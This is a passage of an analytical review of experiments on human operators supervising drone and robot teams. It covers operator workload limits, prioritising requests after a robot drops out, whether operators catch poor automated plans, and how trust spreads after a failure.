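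Thirty people took part, about ten with each version. Each flew two 20-minute missions, one with constant instructions and one with instructions that changed every five minutes. The three versions did not differ significantly in the area covered, the targets found, the time spent tracking them or the number of hostile targets destroyed. With such small groups, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of more than about one standard deviation between two versions. It therefore rules out a large benefit from adjustable objectives, but not a moderate benefit or harm.

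People who used the checkboxes seemed to know more about what was happening. They answered questions about the mission more accurately than users of the single-choice version (p = 0.013) and were better than users of the fixed planner at correcting target labels after new information arrived (p = 0.003). Clare and colleagues write that they also answered the questions significantly better than the fixed group, but the printed p value for that comparison is 0.057. The overall tests count each person's two missions as separate observations. Because each person used only one version, this makes the groups look twice as large as they were, and the overall result for the questions (p = 0.046) might not remain significant after correction.

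The checkboxes did not make operators measurably busier. At two points in the mission with changing instructions, operators who had them answered a message faster than those with fixed objectives, which suggests that they had some attention to spare. They also rated their own performance and confidence highest, although their measured results were no better, so an operator's confidence in such a system is a poor guide to whether it helps.

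The single-choice version was good for pursuing one goal. Its users found more targets in the first five minutes of the mission with changing instructions, when finding targets was the top priority. However, three of its users, and nobody else, destroyed a hostile target while the instructions forbade it. This could be luck, since if three people had made this mistake at random, there would have been about a 9% chance that all three were using the same version. But single-choice users also had to change the objectives more often, an average of 28.3 times per mission compared with 12.4 for the checkboxes, which gave them more chances to leave the wrong objective switched on.

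Clare describes an earlier experiment on planning before a mission, in which six people could adjust up to five weights. They preferred the version that gave them the most control. The version that gave them no control over the weights produced the best plans, judged by target value and mission time, which their instructions emphasised. The participants had also considered risk and distance, so they may have chosen well by their own standards. Human changes to a plan are generally hard to judge because the researchers' score may leave out what the person was trying to improve.

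Clare also doubts that a library of ready-made plans, which Ramchurn and colleagues recommend, would offer enough choice in a complex and uncertain mission. Adjustable objectives are more flexible. For example, a designer could add a checkbox for "move as few robots as possible", which an operator could tick after a drop-out to switch on the penalty for moving robots described earlier. None of the MIT experiments included such an objective.

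### How busy an operator can be

Researchers often cite a limit of about 70% on utilisation, the share of time an operator is busy. Lee, Kolling and Lewis, in *Workload Modeling using Time Windows and Utilization*, trace it to a 1978 study of simulated air traffic control, in which delays grew rapidly as controllers' utilisation rose from 65% to 75%. In a 2007 study of people redirecting cruise missiles, performance fell significantly above 70%. Lee and colleagues report the same effect in the 2010 experiment with OPS-USERS.

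Delays would rise in this range even if the operator's judgement stayed the same. By the queueing formula given earlier, the average time to resolve a request grows by 40% when utilisation rises from 65% to 75%, and by another 67% when it rises from 75% to 85%. The formula has no threshold at 70%. The limit may partly reflect longer queues rather than a sudden decline in how well people think.

Lee and colleagues studied errors in an experiment where 28 people at the University of Pittsburgh directed simulated aircraft by telling each one to slow down, speed up or keep its speed, with one chance to get it right. Choosing a speed that led to a collision, or deciding too late, counted as an error. Breaks of 7.5 to 30 seconds alternated with work periods of 75 to 240 seconds, so everyone was busy about 90% of the time.

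For each moment of work, Lee and colleagues calculated the share of time the person had been busy since the start of the last break. This share began at between 33% and 67%, depending on the length of the break, and rose to about 90%. The probability of an error rose with it along a straight line:

$$P(\text{error}) = 0.235 + 0.136\,u$$

where $u$ is the share of busy time. At $u = 0.33$ the formula gives an error rate of about 28%, and at $u = 0.9$ about 36%. Going from 65% to 75% adds only 1.4 percentage points, so there was no sharp limit at 70% here either.

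The measure $u$ also rises with the time since the last break, so people may have made more errors simply because they had worked longer without a pause. The effect did not build up from one work period to the next, and short, frequent breaks produced about the same error rate as long, rare ones (32.8% to 34.7%). Each trial lasted at most 20 minutes, so these results don't show what happens over a full shift.

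A limit on utilisation also depends on what researchers count as busy. On OPS-USERS, an operator was busy while identifying a target, creating a search task, approving a weapon launch, writing a message or comparing plans, but not while watching the map. Oberacker and colleagues included monitoring in the 78.2% they reported from the Swiss quarry, which is above the usual limit. Without monitoring, the figure would be 50.9%, well below the limit.

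The limit is still useful as a rough guide when planning for drop-outs. In the earlier fan-out example, an operator with five robots needed nearly four minutes to complete a 45-second check after one failed. A limit of 70% would allow her only three robots, which at 15 seconds each take up 60% of a 75-second cycle. If one of those fails, the other two need 30 seconds per cycle, which leaves her enough time to finish the check in a single cycle. The drawback is that the fleet is smaller, and one failure removes a third of it.

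### Several requests at once

An operator may have several requests waiting when a robot drops out. On OPS-USERS, target images, messages and replan prompts all competed for attention, and operators decided for themselves what to do first. The order can matter as much as the total amount of work. Suppose three requests are waiting:

| Request | Time to handle | Loss per second until done |
|---|---|---|
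| Routine replan prompt | 20 s | 0.05 points |
| Target image | 5 s | 0.1 points |
| New plan after a drop-out | 45 s | 0.5 points |

If the operator handles the requests in the order of the table, the delays lose 38.5 points, 35 of them from the drop-out. Handling the drop-out first lowers the total loss to 31. Handling the target image first, then the drop-out and then the routine prompt lowers it to 29, because the image delays the urgent plan by only five seconds. The general rule is to divide each request's loss per second by its handling time and start with the highest result.

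Software could apply this rule and show the operator which request to handle next, but it would need to estimate the losses. Like the planner, it might lack information such as a radio report that someone is alive in the lost drone's area. Operators could also focus too much on the software, as they did on the recommendations in the experiment by Cummings and Mitchell.

The calculation also leaves out the effects of switching tasks. Clare cites earlier studies in which switching reduced people's situation awareness and led to delays and errors. An operator who has almost finished comparing two routine plans may do better to finish before turning to the drop-out, but if she has just begun, she should probably leave the comparison.

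### From routine prompts to lost robots

A routine prompt in OPS-USERS suggests an improvement to a plan that still works. If the operator ignores it, the vehicles carry on, and the mission loses at most that improvement. When a robot drops out, part of the current plan becomes impossible, and each second of delay can leave an area unsearched or a target unwatched. The evidence that frequent prompts do harm therefore doesn't justify delaying a prompt about a failure. If prompts came at fixed intervals of 120 seconds, the operator would learn of a failure at a random moment an average of one minute after it happened.

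In the experiment on objectives, OPS-USERS used a different rule, prompting the operator when a new plan scored at least 5% better than the current one. This would work after a failure only if the software first removed the lost vehicle's contribution from the current plan's score. Suppose the old plan scored 100 with four vehicles and the best plan for the remaining three scores 80. If the software still scores the old plan at 100, the new one looks worse and no prompt appears. If it recalculates the old plan's score as 65, the new plan is 23% better and the software prompts the operator at once.

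Letting drones swap tasks could make some prompts unnecessary. If the helicopter drone failed, the fixed-wing drone might take over its search tasks without the operator's approval, because the list of tasks would stay the same. But no other vehicle in the fleet of four could replace the armed drone, so the plan would lose its tasks and the operator would have to decide what to give up. A drop-out needs the operator's attention less often in a fleet of identical drones than in a mixed fleet like this one.

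In *Mixed-initiative strategies for real-time scheduling of multiple unmanned vehicles*, Clare, Macbeth and Cummings (2012) came closer to this problem by examining how vehicle failures affected the system in outdoor flight tests of several vehicles. In the simulator experiments, prompts came at set times or when the planner found an improvement, so operators had little reason to treat one as more urgent than another. An operator who has dismissed twenty routine prompts may also dismiss one that reports a lost robot.

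A failure should therefore have its own signal, which the operator can't turn off along with the routine prompts. In the experiment with the dial, operators turned the prompts off at some point in 10 of the 87 missions, and one person had them off at the end of all three missions. This did little harm, because the vehicles were still following a valid plan. If the same setting had also turned off drop-out alerts, the lost vehicle's tasks could have stayed undone until the operator happened to look at the map.

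## Experiments on whether operators notice a poor suggested plan

An alert can prompt the operator to review a new plan in time, but her approval protects the mission only if she notices when the plan is poor. Some of the most detailed evidence comes from airline pilots. In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) gave 30 pilots a computer tool for rerouting an aircraft around bad weather, and deliberately included a case in which the tool's suggestion was poor.

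The task resembles replanning after a robot drops out. A plan that made sense at take-off no longer works, the aircraft keeps flying while someone replaces the plan, and the software lacks some of the relevant information. However, the pilots had only one aircraft to manage, and they were experts who averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying.

The tool showed the planned route on a map, along with the current weather and the forecast for an hour ahead. It also calculated the flying time and fuel for each route. Ten pilots, chosen at random, could only sketch routes by clicking on navigation points one by one. Another ten could also set limits on turbulence and rain and ask the computer for the shortest route within them. The last ten had all these tools, and the computer also showed them a suggested route as soon as it detected a problem with the original. All the pilots worked through the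 same four cases in the same order, thinking aloud.

### How a suggestion narrowed the search

In the first case, a line of thunderstorms lay across the route from Portland to Northbrook, near Chicago. All 30 pilots went north of it. Of the 20 who could get a suggestion from the computer, 18 took its route, which passed fairly close to the storm. Of the ten who had to sketch a route without suggestions, only two chose that route, and six stayed further away from the storm.

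Layton and colleagues trace this difference to what each group looked at. Sketchers had to pick the next point on the map, so they zoomed in on the place where the route could turn towards the destination or continue north. There they saw how close the storm would be and began to wonder what would happen if the forecast was wrong. Most pilots with a suggestion looked at the whole country, saw a line that cleared the storm, and accepted it. Six of the ten sketchers worked out more than one route in detail, compared with one in ten in each of the other groups. The researchers admit that they made the same oversight. They had predicted that suggestions would make pilots think less about uncertain forecasts, but had not realised that this applied to the first case.

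The narrower search did no harm here, because all the routes were reasonable. In the second case, suggestions helped. Four sketchers flew south of a storm, where headwinds added about 3% to their fuel use and eight minutes to their flights. Three sketchers had never looked at the winds. Of the 20 pilots who could get suggestions, 19 flew north.

### Who accepted the poor route

The third flight went from Cheyenne to San Antonio through scattered, fast-changing storms. The computer treated the forecast as certain, so it suggested an eastern route through a gap between two severe storms that might merge. A western route was better. The table shows how many of the ten pilots in each group ended up on the computer's route.

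| Version | Case 1: reasonable suggestion | Case 3: poor suggestion | Case 4: debatable suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sketching only | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Suggestion on request | 9 | 3 | 5 |
| Automatic suggestion | 9 | 4 | 7 |

The participants who sketched routes saw no suggestions, so their figures show how many found the suggested route on their own. In the fourth case, the suggested route saved about 2% of the fuel but was on the side the storm was moving towards, and a careful pilot could have chosen either side.

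The acceptance rates for the poor route are weak evidence because the groups were small. Layton and colleagues report no significance test for these rates. If automatic suggestions had made no difference, a gap at least as large as the observed one (one pilot versus four) would still appear about 30% of the time.

The pilots' spoken thoughts show that those with automatic suggestions considered alternatives. Nine of the ten worked out routes in more than one direction, compared with five of the sketchers and three of those who had to ask for a suggestion. Several of the nine drew the western route, found moderate turbulence in its last third, and rejected it for that reason alone. They then returned to the eastern route without considering whether the storms beside it might grow. One pilot who did this said afterwards that he would have preferred the western route. This group would have rated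 as the most careful if care were judged by the number of alternatives examined.

After a drop-out, an operator could likewise judge her own alternative more strictly than the planner's suggestion. Suppose the planner sends drone C to the lost drone's area. The operator tries drone B, sees that it would arrive three minutes later, and goes back to the planner's suggestion without ever having checked C's battery.

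Having people do all the planning themselves does not reliably prevent poor plans. One participant who sketched a route alone arrived at the poor eastern route by repeatedly choosing the best-looking next point and never comparing whole routes. Another went all the way around the storms and used 24% more fuel than the western route needed.

Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997), in *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems*, studied 30 pilots and 27 dispatchers, the airline staff who plan flights from the ground. The pilots appear to be those from the 1994 experiment, so only the dispatchers are new evidence. The paper concluded that a suggestion that comes early in a person's thinking affects how they read the situation as well as how they judge the alternatives. A poor suggestion can push them strongly towards a poor decision.

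Letting operators study the map before the suggestion appears may not stop them from accepting a poor route. In the version closest to this, which gave suggestions on request, three of the ten users still took the poor route. After a drop-out, the delay would also leave the lost robot's tasks undone for longer.

### Approval under time pressure

The flight-planning pilots had time to try several routes, and some sketched six before choosing. An operator with five drones in the air may have only seconds. In *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, Olson and Sarter (2001) tested management by consent, meaning approval before execution, under time pressure. Thirty Boeing 757 pilots each flew eight simulated descents while responding to instructions from air traffic control. Every descent contained a conflict, either because the instruction had incompatible goals or because the aircraft's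 automation carried out a sound instruction in an unsuitable way.

The pilots often failed to detect the conflict and let the automation go ahead, especially when time was short. They did worst when the fault lay in how the automation carried out an instruction, and were most likely to miss it when the automation did more than they expected. Olson and Sarter blame poor feedback from the system and the pilots' difficulty predicting what it would do next. Every descent contained a conflict, so the experiment does not show how often pilots would have rejected a sound action.

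Olson (2000), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, describes a fatal case of the same kind of misunderstanding. In January 1992 the crew of an Airbus A320 approaching Strasbourg tried to set a descent angle of 3.0 degrees. The autopilot was in a mode that treated the entry as a descent rate of 3,300 feet per minute, and the aircraft crashed several miles short of the runway. Olson also notes that errors are harder to catch when there is a delay between an entry and its effect. For example, a route typed in before take-off may not matter until hours later.

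Operators could miss similar details in a drone plan. In the max-sum example, the operator reassigned only drone A, but the planner also moved drone B. The 757 pilots missed this kind of extra change most often. A planner could mark every change the operator did not request, so that she would at least know where to look. Marking changes would help less with an error in how a drone flies its route, because most allocation screens show only where each drone is going.

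### What it takes for checking to pay

Suppose that 10% of a planner's suggestions are bad, and that the operator rejects 60% of the bad plans and 10% of the good ones. In 100 plans, this gives:

| | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 10 bad plans | 4 | 6 |
| 90 good plans | 81 | 9 |

She rejects six poor plans, accepts four and also rejects nine good ones. Her rejection rates happen to match those of the ten pilots with automatic suggestions, six of whom avoided the poor route in the third case and one of whom turned down the reasonable route in the first. With only ten pilots, however, the true rejection rate for poor plans could plausibly be anywhere from about 26% to 88%.

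Counting correct decisions makes the operator look harmful. Accepting every plan would be right 90 times in 100, while she is right only 87 times. More than half of her rejections are also mistakes. But letting a bad plan through may cost far more than turning down a good one. If $B$ is the loss from carrying out a bad plan, $G$ the loss from rejecting a good one, and $C$ the cost of the time spent on each check, then checking all 100 plans pays if

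$$6B > 9G + 100C$$

Even if checking took no time, a bad plan would have to do more than one and a half times as much harm as losing a good one.

In the earlier example of when to ask the operator, a good plan was worth 95 points, a bad one 20, and a good plan that the operator spoiled 60, so $B$ is 75 and $G$ is 35. Catching six errors gains 450 points and spoiling nine good plans loses 315, which leaves a gain of 135 points, or 1.35 per plan. If the mission loses 0.5 points for each second of waiting, a check can take at most 2.7 seconds, and if it loses 0.1 points, the limit is 13.5 seconds.

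Whether checking helps depends as much on the share of bad plans as on the operator's skill. With the same rejection rates and losses, checking does more harm than good once fewer than about 7% of plans are bad, even if it takes no time. A better planner could therefore make checking harmful, although an operator who saw fewer bad plans would probably also reject fewer good ones.

Both losses depend on what happens after a rejection. $G$ is small if the planner immediately offers another plan that is almost as good, and large if the operator has to build one by hand while five drones hover. The formula also counts the full benefit of rejecting each bad plan, which is too much if the operator's replacement is no better. Averages are a poor guide when a bad plan could send a drone into the path of a rescue helicopter. A team might then accept the rejection of many good plans to prevent one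 such error.

Researchers sometimes use the rule of thumb that imperfect automation can still improve performance if it is right more than about 80% of the time. McCarley and Wickens cite work that suggests this threshold in *Human Factors Implications of UAVs in the National Airspace*, but stress that it is far from absolute. A planner whose suggestions are good 90% of the time exceeds the threshold, which is a reason to use it but doesn't establish whether anyone should check its plans.

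### Approval against veto

Suppose the operator can veto any of the same 100 plans but checks only half of them before the veto period ends. On average, she then catches three errors, lets seven through and wrongly vetoes four or five good plans. With the points above, her checks gain about 68 points instead of 135, but no plan waits longer than the veto period.

This assumes that the plans the operator misses are no worse than the others. That may not be true in a storm, which could keep the operator busy and also make the planner's suggestions less reliable.

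In the four-drone experiment by Cummings and Mitchell, the version with a 30-second veto performed best on several measures but also had more incidents in which a drone mistakenly destroyed a friendly target. Each version had so few participants that one careless person could account for much of the difference. The pattern still fits the idea that a veto saves time on routine decisions but lets more serious errors through. A mission score that gave every target the same weight could hide this trade-off.

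A designer can also combine the two rules, letting the operator veto ordinary reallocations but requiring the operator's approval before a drone flies over people or fires a weapon. This works only if the software detects that a plan is dangerous, which it would not have done in the third flight-planning case.

### Showing the operator more

If poor feedback causes missed errors, better displays should help. Layton and colleagues suggest that the computer show the best route of each kind, such as one north and one south of a storm, so that the pilot has to look at the weather to choose between them. A drone team's display could similarly show the best plan that replaces the lost drone next to the best plan that leaves its area until later. Layton and colleagues also suggest a warning when a route passes close to a developing problem. They did not test either idea and caution that people might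 fixate on the options shown and overlook a better one.

When bad plans are rare, false alarms can outnumber correct ones, whether they come from an operator or an automated warning. If one plan in ten were bad, a system that flagged 60% of bad plans and 10% of good ones would be wrong in nine of every fifteen warnings. McCarley and Wickens expect this problem in systems that warn of collisions between aircraft, where real conflicts are rare and missing one is so dangerous that designers accept many false alarms.

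More detail does not always improve decisions. Goodrich, McLain and colleagues (2007), in *Managing Autonomy in Robot Teams*, asked 30 people to choose plans for three robots that had to cross dangerous ground and reach their targets at coordinated times. Participants used four displays:

- a graph of each robot's risk against its arrival time
- a map of the dangerous areas and possible paths
- a list of feasible arrival times
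- bars showing the risk to each robot and to the team

With the map, they could change one robot's path, and the software adjusted the others to keep the timing right.

People rated the map significantly harder to use on the NASA-TLX and chose riskier plans with it. The time they took generally did not differ significantly, but they were faster with the map when some regions were off limits. Goodrich and colleagues conclude that people managing a group of robots may do better by adjusting outcomes such as risk and timing than by changing the robots' paths.

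This result could mislead about how well operators catch errors, because the experiment scored plans by the same risk figures that the graph and the bars displayed, and assumed those figures were correct. An operator who chooses the lowest bar will do well as long as the bars are accurate. If the planner has missed a storm, the bars will be wrong too, and the operator has a better chance of spotting the mistake on a map that shows the weather. An operator who has to check a plan therefore probably needs both the projected outcomes and the information behind them.

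In the Southampton study of parcel-carrying drones, the predictions helped people only to decide how many drones to use, which is easier than judging whether a particular allocation is sound.

A test of any such display has to count both the bad plans operators miss and the good plans lost. Under the scoring above, a display that raises the number of bad plans caught from six to eight gains 150 points per 100 plans, while one that halves the number of good plans lost gains about 158. A study that reports only how many bad plans people catch would omit the second benefit, and could lead to recommending a display that makes operators suspicious of everything. The next section covers explanations that a robot gives after it has failed, which serve a different purpose.

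### When the team can manage alone

A capable team also gives the operator less reason to watch it. In another experiment by Goodrich and colleagues, 16 people guided a simulated robot through a maze while solving arithmetic problems. They either steered it continuously or set a series of points for it to follow. The robot occasionally got stuck, and without an alert, people who had set points were significantly slower to notice and deal with this than those who steered. An alert with a sound and a flashing icon removed the difference.

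In a third experiment, eleven participants each directed a team of three robots that had to catch three others. Two robots had to be near an opponent at the same time to catch it. At random moments, a game of Tetris interrupted the participants and forced them to neglect the team, because they could neither see nor command the robots. The robots could move as a group on command, and in some versions they could also start searching or follow an opponent without an order. They did not allocate tasks among themselves as a drone planner does.

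Few people used the group command when the robots stopped at the end of the move, and the robots accomplished little while those people were away. More people used it when the robots carried on by themselves afterwards. In that version, the robots made fewer contacts with opponents while people were directing them, and many more while people played Tetris, than in a version with the same individual behaviours but no group command. Goodrich and colleagues infer that people spent more of their time planning, and that their plans worked better when they looked away. This is encouraging for an operator who has to leave her map to help with a video, but the experiment did not test whether people who came back to the robots noticed that something had gone wrong.

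The alert in the maze worked because software can easily detect a stopped robot. A drone team carrying out a poor plan keeps moving, and every drone may be exactly where the planner sent it. An alarm for stopped robots would not sound, and an operator who looked back at the map after watching the video would see five icons moving normally.

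## Experiments on trust after a robot fails

After a robot drops out, an operator decides how closely to check the map based partly on which parts of the system she still trusts. If a drone has gone down with a flat battery, she has good reason to doubt that drone and perhaps others with batteries of the same age, but little reason to doubt the planner unless it sent the drone further than its charge allowed. In several experiments, however, people did not judge the parts of a system separately in this way.

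Lopez (2022), in *Enhancing component specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design*, distinguishes component-specific trust from system-wide trust. A driver whose adaptive cruise control fails shows component-specific trust if she distrusts only the cruise control, and system-wide trust if she also begins to distrust the car's other automated functions.

### When distrust should spread

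System-wide distrust is sometimes reasonable. Suppose all six drones in a team use batteries from one batch, and one batch in ten is faulty. A drone fails during a mission with a probability of 5% if the batch is good and 40% if it is faulty, so each drone starts with an 8.5% chance of failing. After the first failure, the probability that the batch is faulty is

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.4}{0.1 \times 0.4 + 0.9 \times 0.05} \approx 0.47$$

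and the chance of failure for each of the other five rises to about 21%. An operator who now watches them more closely is right to do so. If a bird had brought the first drone down, their chance of failing would still be 8.5%. In neither case has she learned anything about how well the planner divides up the work.

If the parts of a system fail independently, it is a mistake to trust all of them less after one fails. Most of the experiments tested this situation.

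### One inaccurate drone among four

In *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation* (Keller and Rice, 2009), 36 people watched two gauges during a simulated drone flight while also doing a tracking task. Each gauge had its own automated aid, and one aid was more reliable than the other. People seemed to combine their experience of both aids into one estimate for the whole system rather than judge each aid separately. In a 2010 article, Keller and Rice described a "pull-down" effect, in which one unreliable aid lowers people's trust in similar aids that work well.

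Shaw (2022), in *Evaluating factors that affect trust calibration*, tested the effect with simulated drones. Each of 161 students supervised four drones that flew to targets autonomously, and software labelled each target as enemy or friendly. Students could look at a photograph for up to 2.5 seconds before accepting the label, or accept it without looking. In some groups, the first drone's labels were right only 70% of the time, while the other three drones' labels were always right. Some students were told each drone's accuracy beforehand and received feedback after every answer, while the rest had to work out the accuracy themselves.

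Students without this information gave all four drones roughly the same trust ratings and checked their labels about equally often, even when one drone was inaccurate. Those with the information rated the inaccurate drone lower than the others but performed only slightly better, which Shaw does not count as an improvement. Shaw charts the ratings without giving exact figures. These students received the accuracy rates and the feedback together, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two.

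Checking every drone equally wastes effort when one is less accurate than the others. Suppose four drones label ten targets each, the inaccurate one gets three wrong, the others get none wrong, and the operator has time to check ten photographs. If she reads them correctly, she finds an average of 0.75 errors by picking photographs at random from all four drones, and all three by checking only the inaccurate drone's.

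Walliser, de Visser and Shaw (2016), in *Application of a System-Wide Trust Strategy when Supervising Multiple Autonomous Agents*, describe what seems to be the same experiment or a very similar one, with a different emphasis. They report that when one drone was inaccurate and participants had performance information, participants rated the other drones as less trustworthy, although these were always correct. Participants also checked labels more often, spent longer checking them and were less accurate. In Shaw's account, by contrast, the information helped people tell the drones apart.

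Both accounts can be true if trust spreads partially. Let $r_i$ be the accuracy of drone $i$, $\bar r$ the average accuracy of the team, and $s$ the degree of spread, from 0 to 1. A simple way to write a person's trust in drone $i$ is

$$T_i = (1-s)\,r_i + s\,\bar r$$

With no spread, trust matches each drone's accuracy. With complete spread, trust in all four drones is 92.5%, which is too low for three of them and far too high for the fourth. With $s = 0.5$, trust is about 81% for the inaccurate drone and 96% for the others. The person then distinguishes between the drones, as Shaw reports, but still trusts the accurate ones less than their accuracy warrants, as Walliser and colleagues report. Information may therefore reduce the spread without removing it. Shaw also suggests that people might judge drones separately more easily if the drones were of different kinds, but did not test this.

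### From wrong labels to lost robots

A drone that mislabels targets stays in the team, so the operator has to decide how much to trust its labels. After a drone drops out, she no longer relies on it, and only her trust in the other drones and the planner matters. Neither the gauge experiment nor the drone experiment measured trust in a planner that reallocates tasks.

In *The Effect of Asset Degradation on Trust in Swarms*, Capiola, Hamdan and colleagues (2024) studied a failure closer to a hardware loss. In an online experiment, they varied how many robots in a swarm were degraded and asked participants how willing they would be to rely on the swarm. Participants were less willing to rely on a more degraded swarm, even after the researchers controlled for how many targets it reached. Participants also thought that a more degraded swarm explored less efficiently and was worse at avoiding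 obstacles and staying together.

Some of this caution may be sensible. Members of a swarm steer by their nearest neighbours, so a faulty member can disturb healthy ones, and a swarm that has reached its targets so far may not keep doing so. The result would be clearer evidence that the caution is mistaken if the remaining robots worked independently. Capiola and colleagues recommend displays that show both the swarm's health and its performance, so that people don't abandon a swarm that still works or rely on one that doesn't.

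Experience may also limit the spread of distrust. Dolan (2024), in *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics*, describes a US Air Force study in which experienced fighter pilots could tell reliable drones from unreliable ones. Most of the evidence for the pull-down effect comes from people new to the system, such as students in laboratory studies. Professional operators may be less prone to the effect, although fighter pilots are unusually well trained.

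### Trust during the mission and before it

A questionnaire at the end of a mission can miss an earlier loss of trust. In *Impact of Robot Failures and Feedback on Real-Time Trust*, Desai, Kaniarasu and colleagues (2013) therefore asked people about their trust repeatedly while they worked with a robot whose reliability dropped at different points in the run. Early drops in reliability lowered trust during the run, but ratings at the end did not show this. Trust also lagged behind changes in the robot's reliability. So an operator whose drone fails in the second minute could distrust good plans for some time and still report normal trust at the end.

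People in this experiment could also choose how much control to leave to the robot. Feedback about the robot's confidence changed this choice without a matching change in trust. Someone who switches autonomy off may therefore be responding sensibly to a warning rather than losing trust in the robot.

What operators hear before a mission can also affect their trust in automation and how well the system performs. In *Influencing Trust for Human-Automation Collaborative Scheduling of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, Clare, Cummings and Repenning (2015) gave three groups of operators different preparation before the operators supervised simulated vehicles with an automated scheduler. Operators who often played video games tended to trust the scheduler too much. Among these gamers, those whose preparation lowered their trust achieved about 10% better system performance than those whose preparation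 raised it.

The result concerns one subgroup, so it needs to be replicated. It still contradicts the assumption that more trust is always better. A designer who measured only trust would have chosen the preparation that led to worse performance.

### Explaining the failure

In the battery example, the operator's best response depends on why the drone failed. If she learns that a bird hit it, she can leave the others alone. If she learns that the battery was faulty, she should check the others before sending one of them to the far end of the search area. A good explanation can therefore lower trust as well as raise it.

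*Enabling and Assessing Trust when Cooperating with Robots in Disaster Response (EASIER)* (Frering, Eder and colleagues, 2022) describes software that explains why a robot could not plan a movement. It identifies which of the planner's constraints caused the failure, for example that an arm cannot reach a valve without hitting a wall. The search time grows only logarithmically with the number of constraints. In a user study with a research robot, these explanations significantly improved trust and task performance.

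Better performance suggests that the explanations contained useful information. However, a robot that cannot find a path is still present and can try again, and its software can list the constraints it checked. A drone that has lost radio contact may leave no evidence of the cause. When it leaves none, the accurate message is "cause unknown", and a plausible guess could do harm. If the software reported a gust when the real cause was a faulty batch, the operator would trust the other five drones too much.

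### Adjusting autonomy to trust

A robot can also change how independently it acts according to how much its operator seems to trust it. Li and Zhang (2023), in *Trust-Preserved Human-Robot Shared Autonomy enabled by Bayesian Relational Event Modeling*, tested this with 16 students in a simulated search and rescue mission. Each student controlled one human rescuer and could give orders to two robots. Only the robots could put out fires, carry injured victims and detect a gas leak that would eventually cause an explosion, but they needed the human to treat the injured.

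An order could conflict with the task a robot judged most urgent, such as shutting off the gas. The robot's autonomy level was the probability that it would then follow its own judgement instead of the order. At a level of 0.9, it obeyed a conflicting order one time in ten.

The software estimated trust from the messages that people sent. It used a model in which the rate of each kind of message depends on earlier messages, on who is sending, and on trust:

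$$\lambda = \lambda_0 \exp\Big(\sum_{p} \theta_p S_p\Big)$$

Here each $S_p$ is one of these influences and $\theta_p$ is its weight, which the software learned for each person in a practice session. Suppose someone who trusts a robot asks for its status once a minute on average, and someone who distrusts it asks three times a minute. If trust and distrust are equally likely at first and the person asks five times in two minutes, the probability of distrust rises to about 82%.

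This inference could be wrong after a drop-out. An operator who has just lost a drone may ask where the others are because she needs to plan, and the software would count her questions as distrust. Li and Zhang did not test this, since no robot dropped out of their missions.

They compared two versions of the robots. In the baseline, each robot kept a fixed autonomy level, set from the trust the student reported after practice. In the other version, the robots adjusted their autonomy during the mission and tried to build or repair trust with messages, for example by explaining a decision, asking for confirmation or stating the probability of danger. With the second version, students completed almost every mission without an explosion, a significant improvement (p < 0.001), and sent fewer commands (p < 0.05). The duration of successful missions did not differ significantly. All 16 students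 preferred the second version, although two wanted a manual override.

It is unclear how much of this came from repairing trust. Li and Zhang observed that people tended to have little trust in the robots at first, which would have left the baseline robots with low autonomy for the whole mission. Such robots often obeyed orders that conflicted with responding to an urgent gas leak. The adaptive robots could become more independent, and they had information that the human lacked. Testing a third version with high fixed autonomy and no messages would show whether independence alone prevented the explosions.

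The experiment's design also meant that people were right to trust the robots more, because the robots had more information about the gas than the person did. If a robot's gas sensor were faulty, the same reassuring messages could persuade someone to accept a bad decision. The students rated how much they trusted the robots' awareness of the situation, but Li and Zhang did not compare these ratings with how often the robots were right.

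Researchers disagree on which way control should move as trust in a robot rises. In Li and Zhang's scheme, the robot normally gains independence. Wang, Humphrey and colleagues (2017), in *Trust-based Multi-Robot Symbolic Motion Planning with a Human-in-the-Loop*, propose that a trusted robot suggest switching to manual planning. Their automatic planner avoids any region that might contain an obstacle, whereas an operator watching through the robot's camera can guide it through a narrow gap on a shorter route. The operator takes this risk only with a robot she trusts. The scheme was demonstrated in simulations with direct human input. After a drop-out, it could give the operator more steering to do just when she has to check a new plan.

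### A model of trust after a reallocation

Liao, Wang and Zheng (2018), in *Human-Robot Trust Integrated Task Allocation and Symbolic Motion Planning*, go further and let trust decide which robot gets which task. Their planner looks for the allocation with the highest total trust, and the operator's acceptance of a new allocation then changes her trust in each robot. In a shortened form, the average trust in robot $i$ is

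$$T_i(t) = A\,T_i(t-1) + F_i(t) + E_1 R_i(n) - E_2 R_i(n-1)$$

The first term carries over part of the earlier trust. $F_i$ combines the effects of the robot's performance, its battery, nearby obstacles and the number of robots under supervision. $R_i(n)$ is the effect of the $n$th reallocation. For each task it can do, a robot gains $\mu/I$ if it receives the task and loses $\nu/I$ if another robot receives it, where $I$ is the number of robots.

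In the paper's simulation, five robots shared seven tasks. When robot 5 finished its only task, two tasks were open to reallocation. The planner gave one to robot 2 instead of robot 3 because trust in robot 2 was higher (0.317 versus 0.282). It gave the other to robot 5 instead of robot 1 for the same reason (0.367 versus 0.357). After the operator accepted, trust in robots 2 and 5 rose because of their new tasks, while trust in robots 1 and 3 fell because of the tasks they had lost.

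Robots 1 and 3 had done nothing wrong. The effect can also reinforce itself. If $\mu$ and $\nu$ were 0.25 and $E_1$ were 1, each task would raise or lower trust by 0.05, more than either of the gaps that decided the reallocation. A robot that won one task by a narrow margin would then be more likely to win the next. The model builds a kind of system-wide trust into the planning, although the experiments above suggest that designers should try to reduce such trust.

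When a robot's battery is low, the model divides the robot's credit for good performance by the number of abilities it has, so a robot with three abilities keeps a third of the credit. This lowers trust in that robot but not in the others, which is appropriate if only one battery is weak. But the model has no separate value for trust in the planner, so it cannot represent an operator who trusts every robot but thinks the new allocation is foolish.

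The trigger is also unsuitable for drop-outs. The software prompts the operator about a reallocation when a robot has completed a task and trust is high enough. A lost robot cannot complete its task, and its failure may lower trust, so the software might not prompt the operator when the team most needs a new plan.

Liao and colleagues state that the coefficients come from tests with people, citing a 2015 study of human-robot collaboration in manufacturing. Their own results come only from the simulation, and they do not compare the model's predictions with anyone's trust after a real reallocation. The model therefore shows how such a system could work, but it is not evidence that accepting a plan changes trust in this way.

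### Whether handover preserves trust

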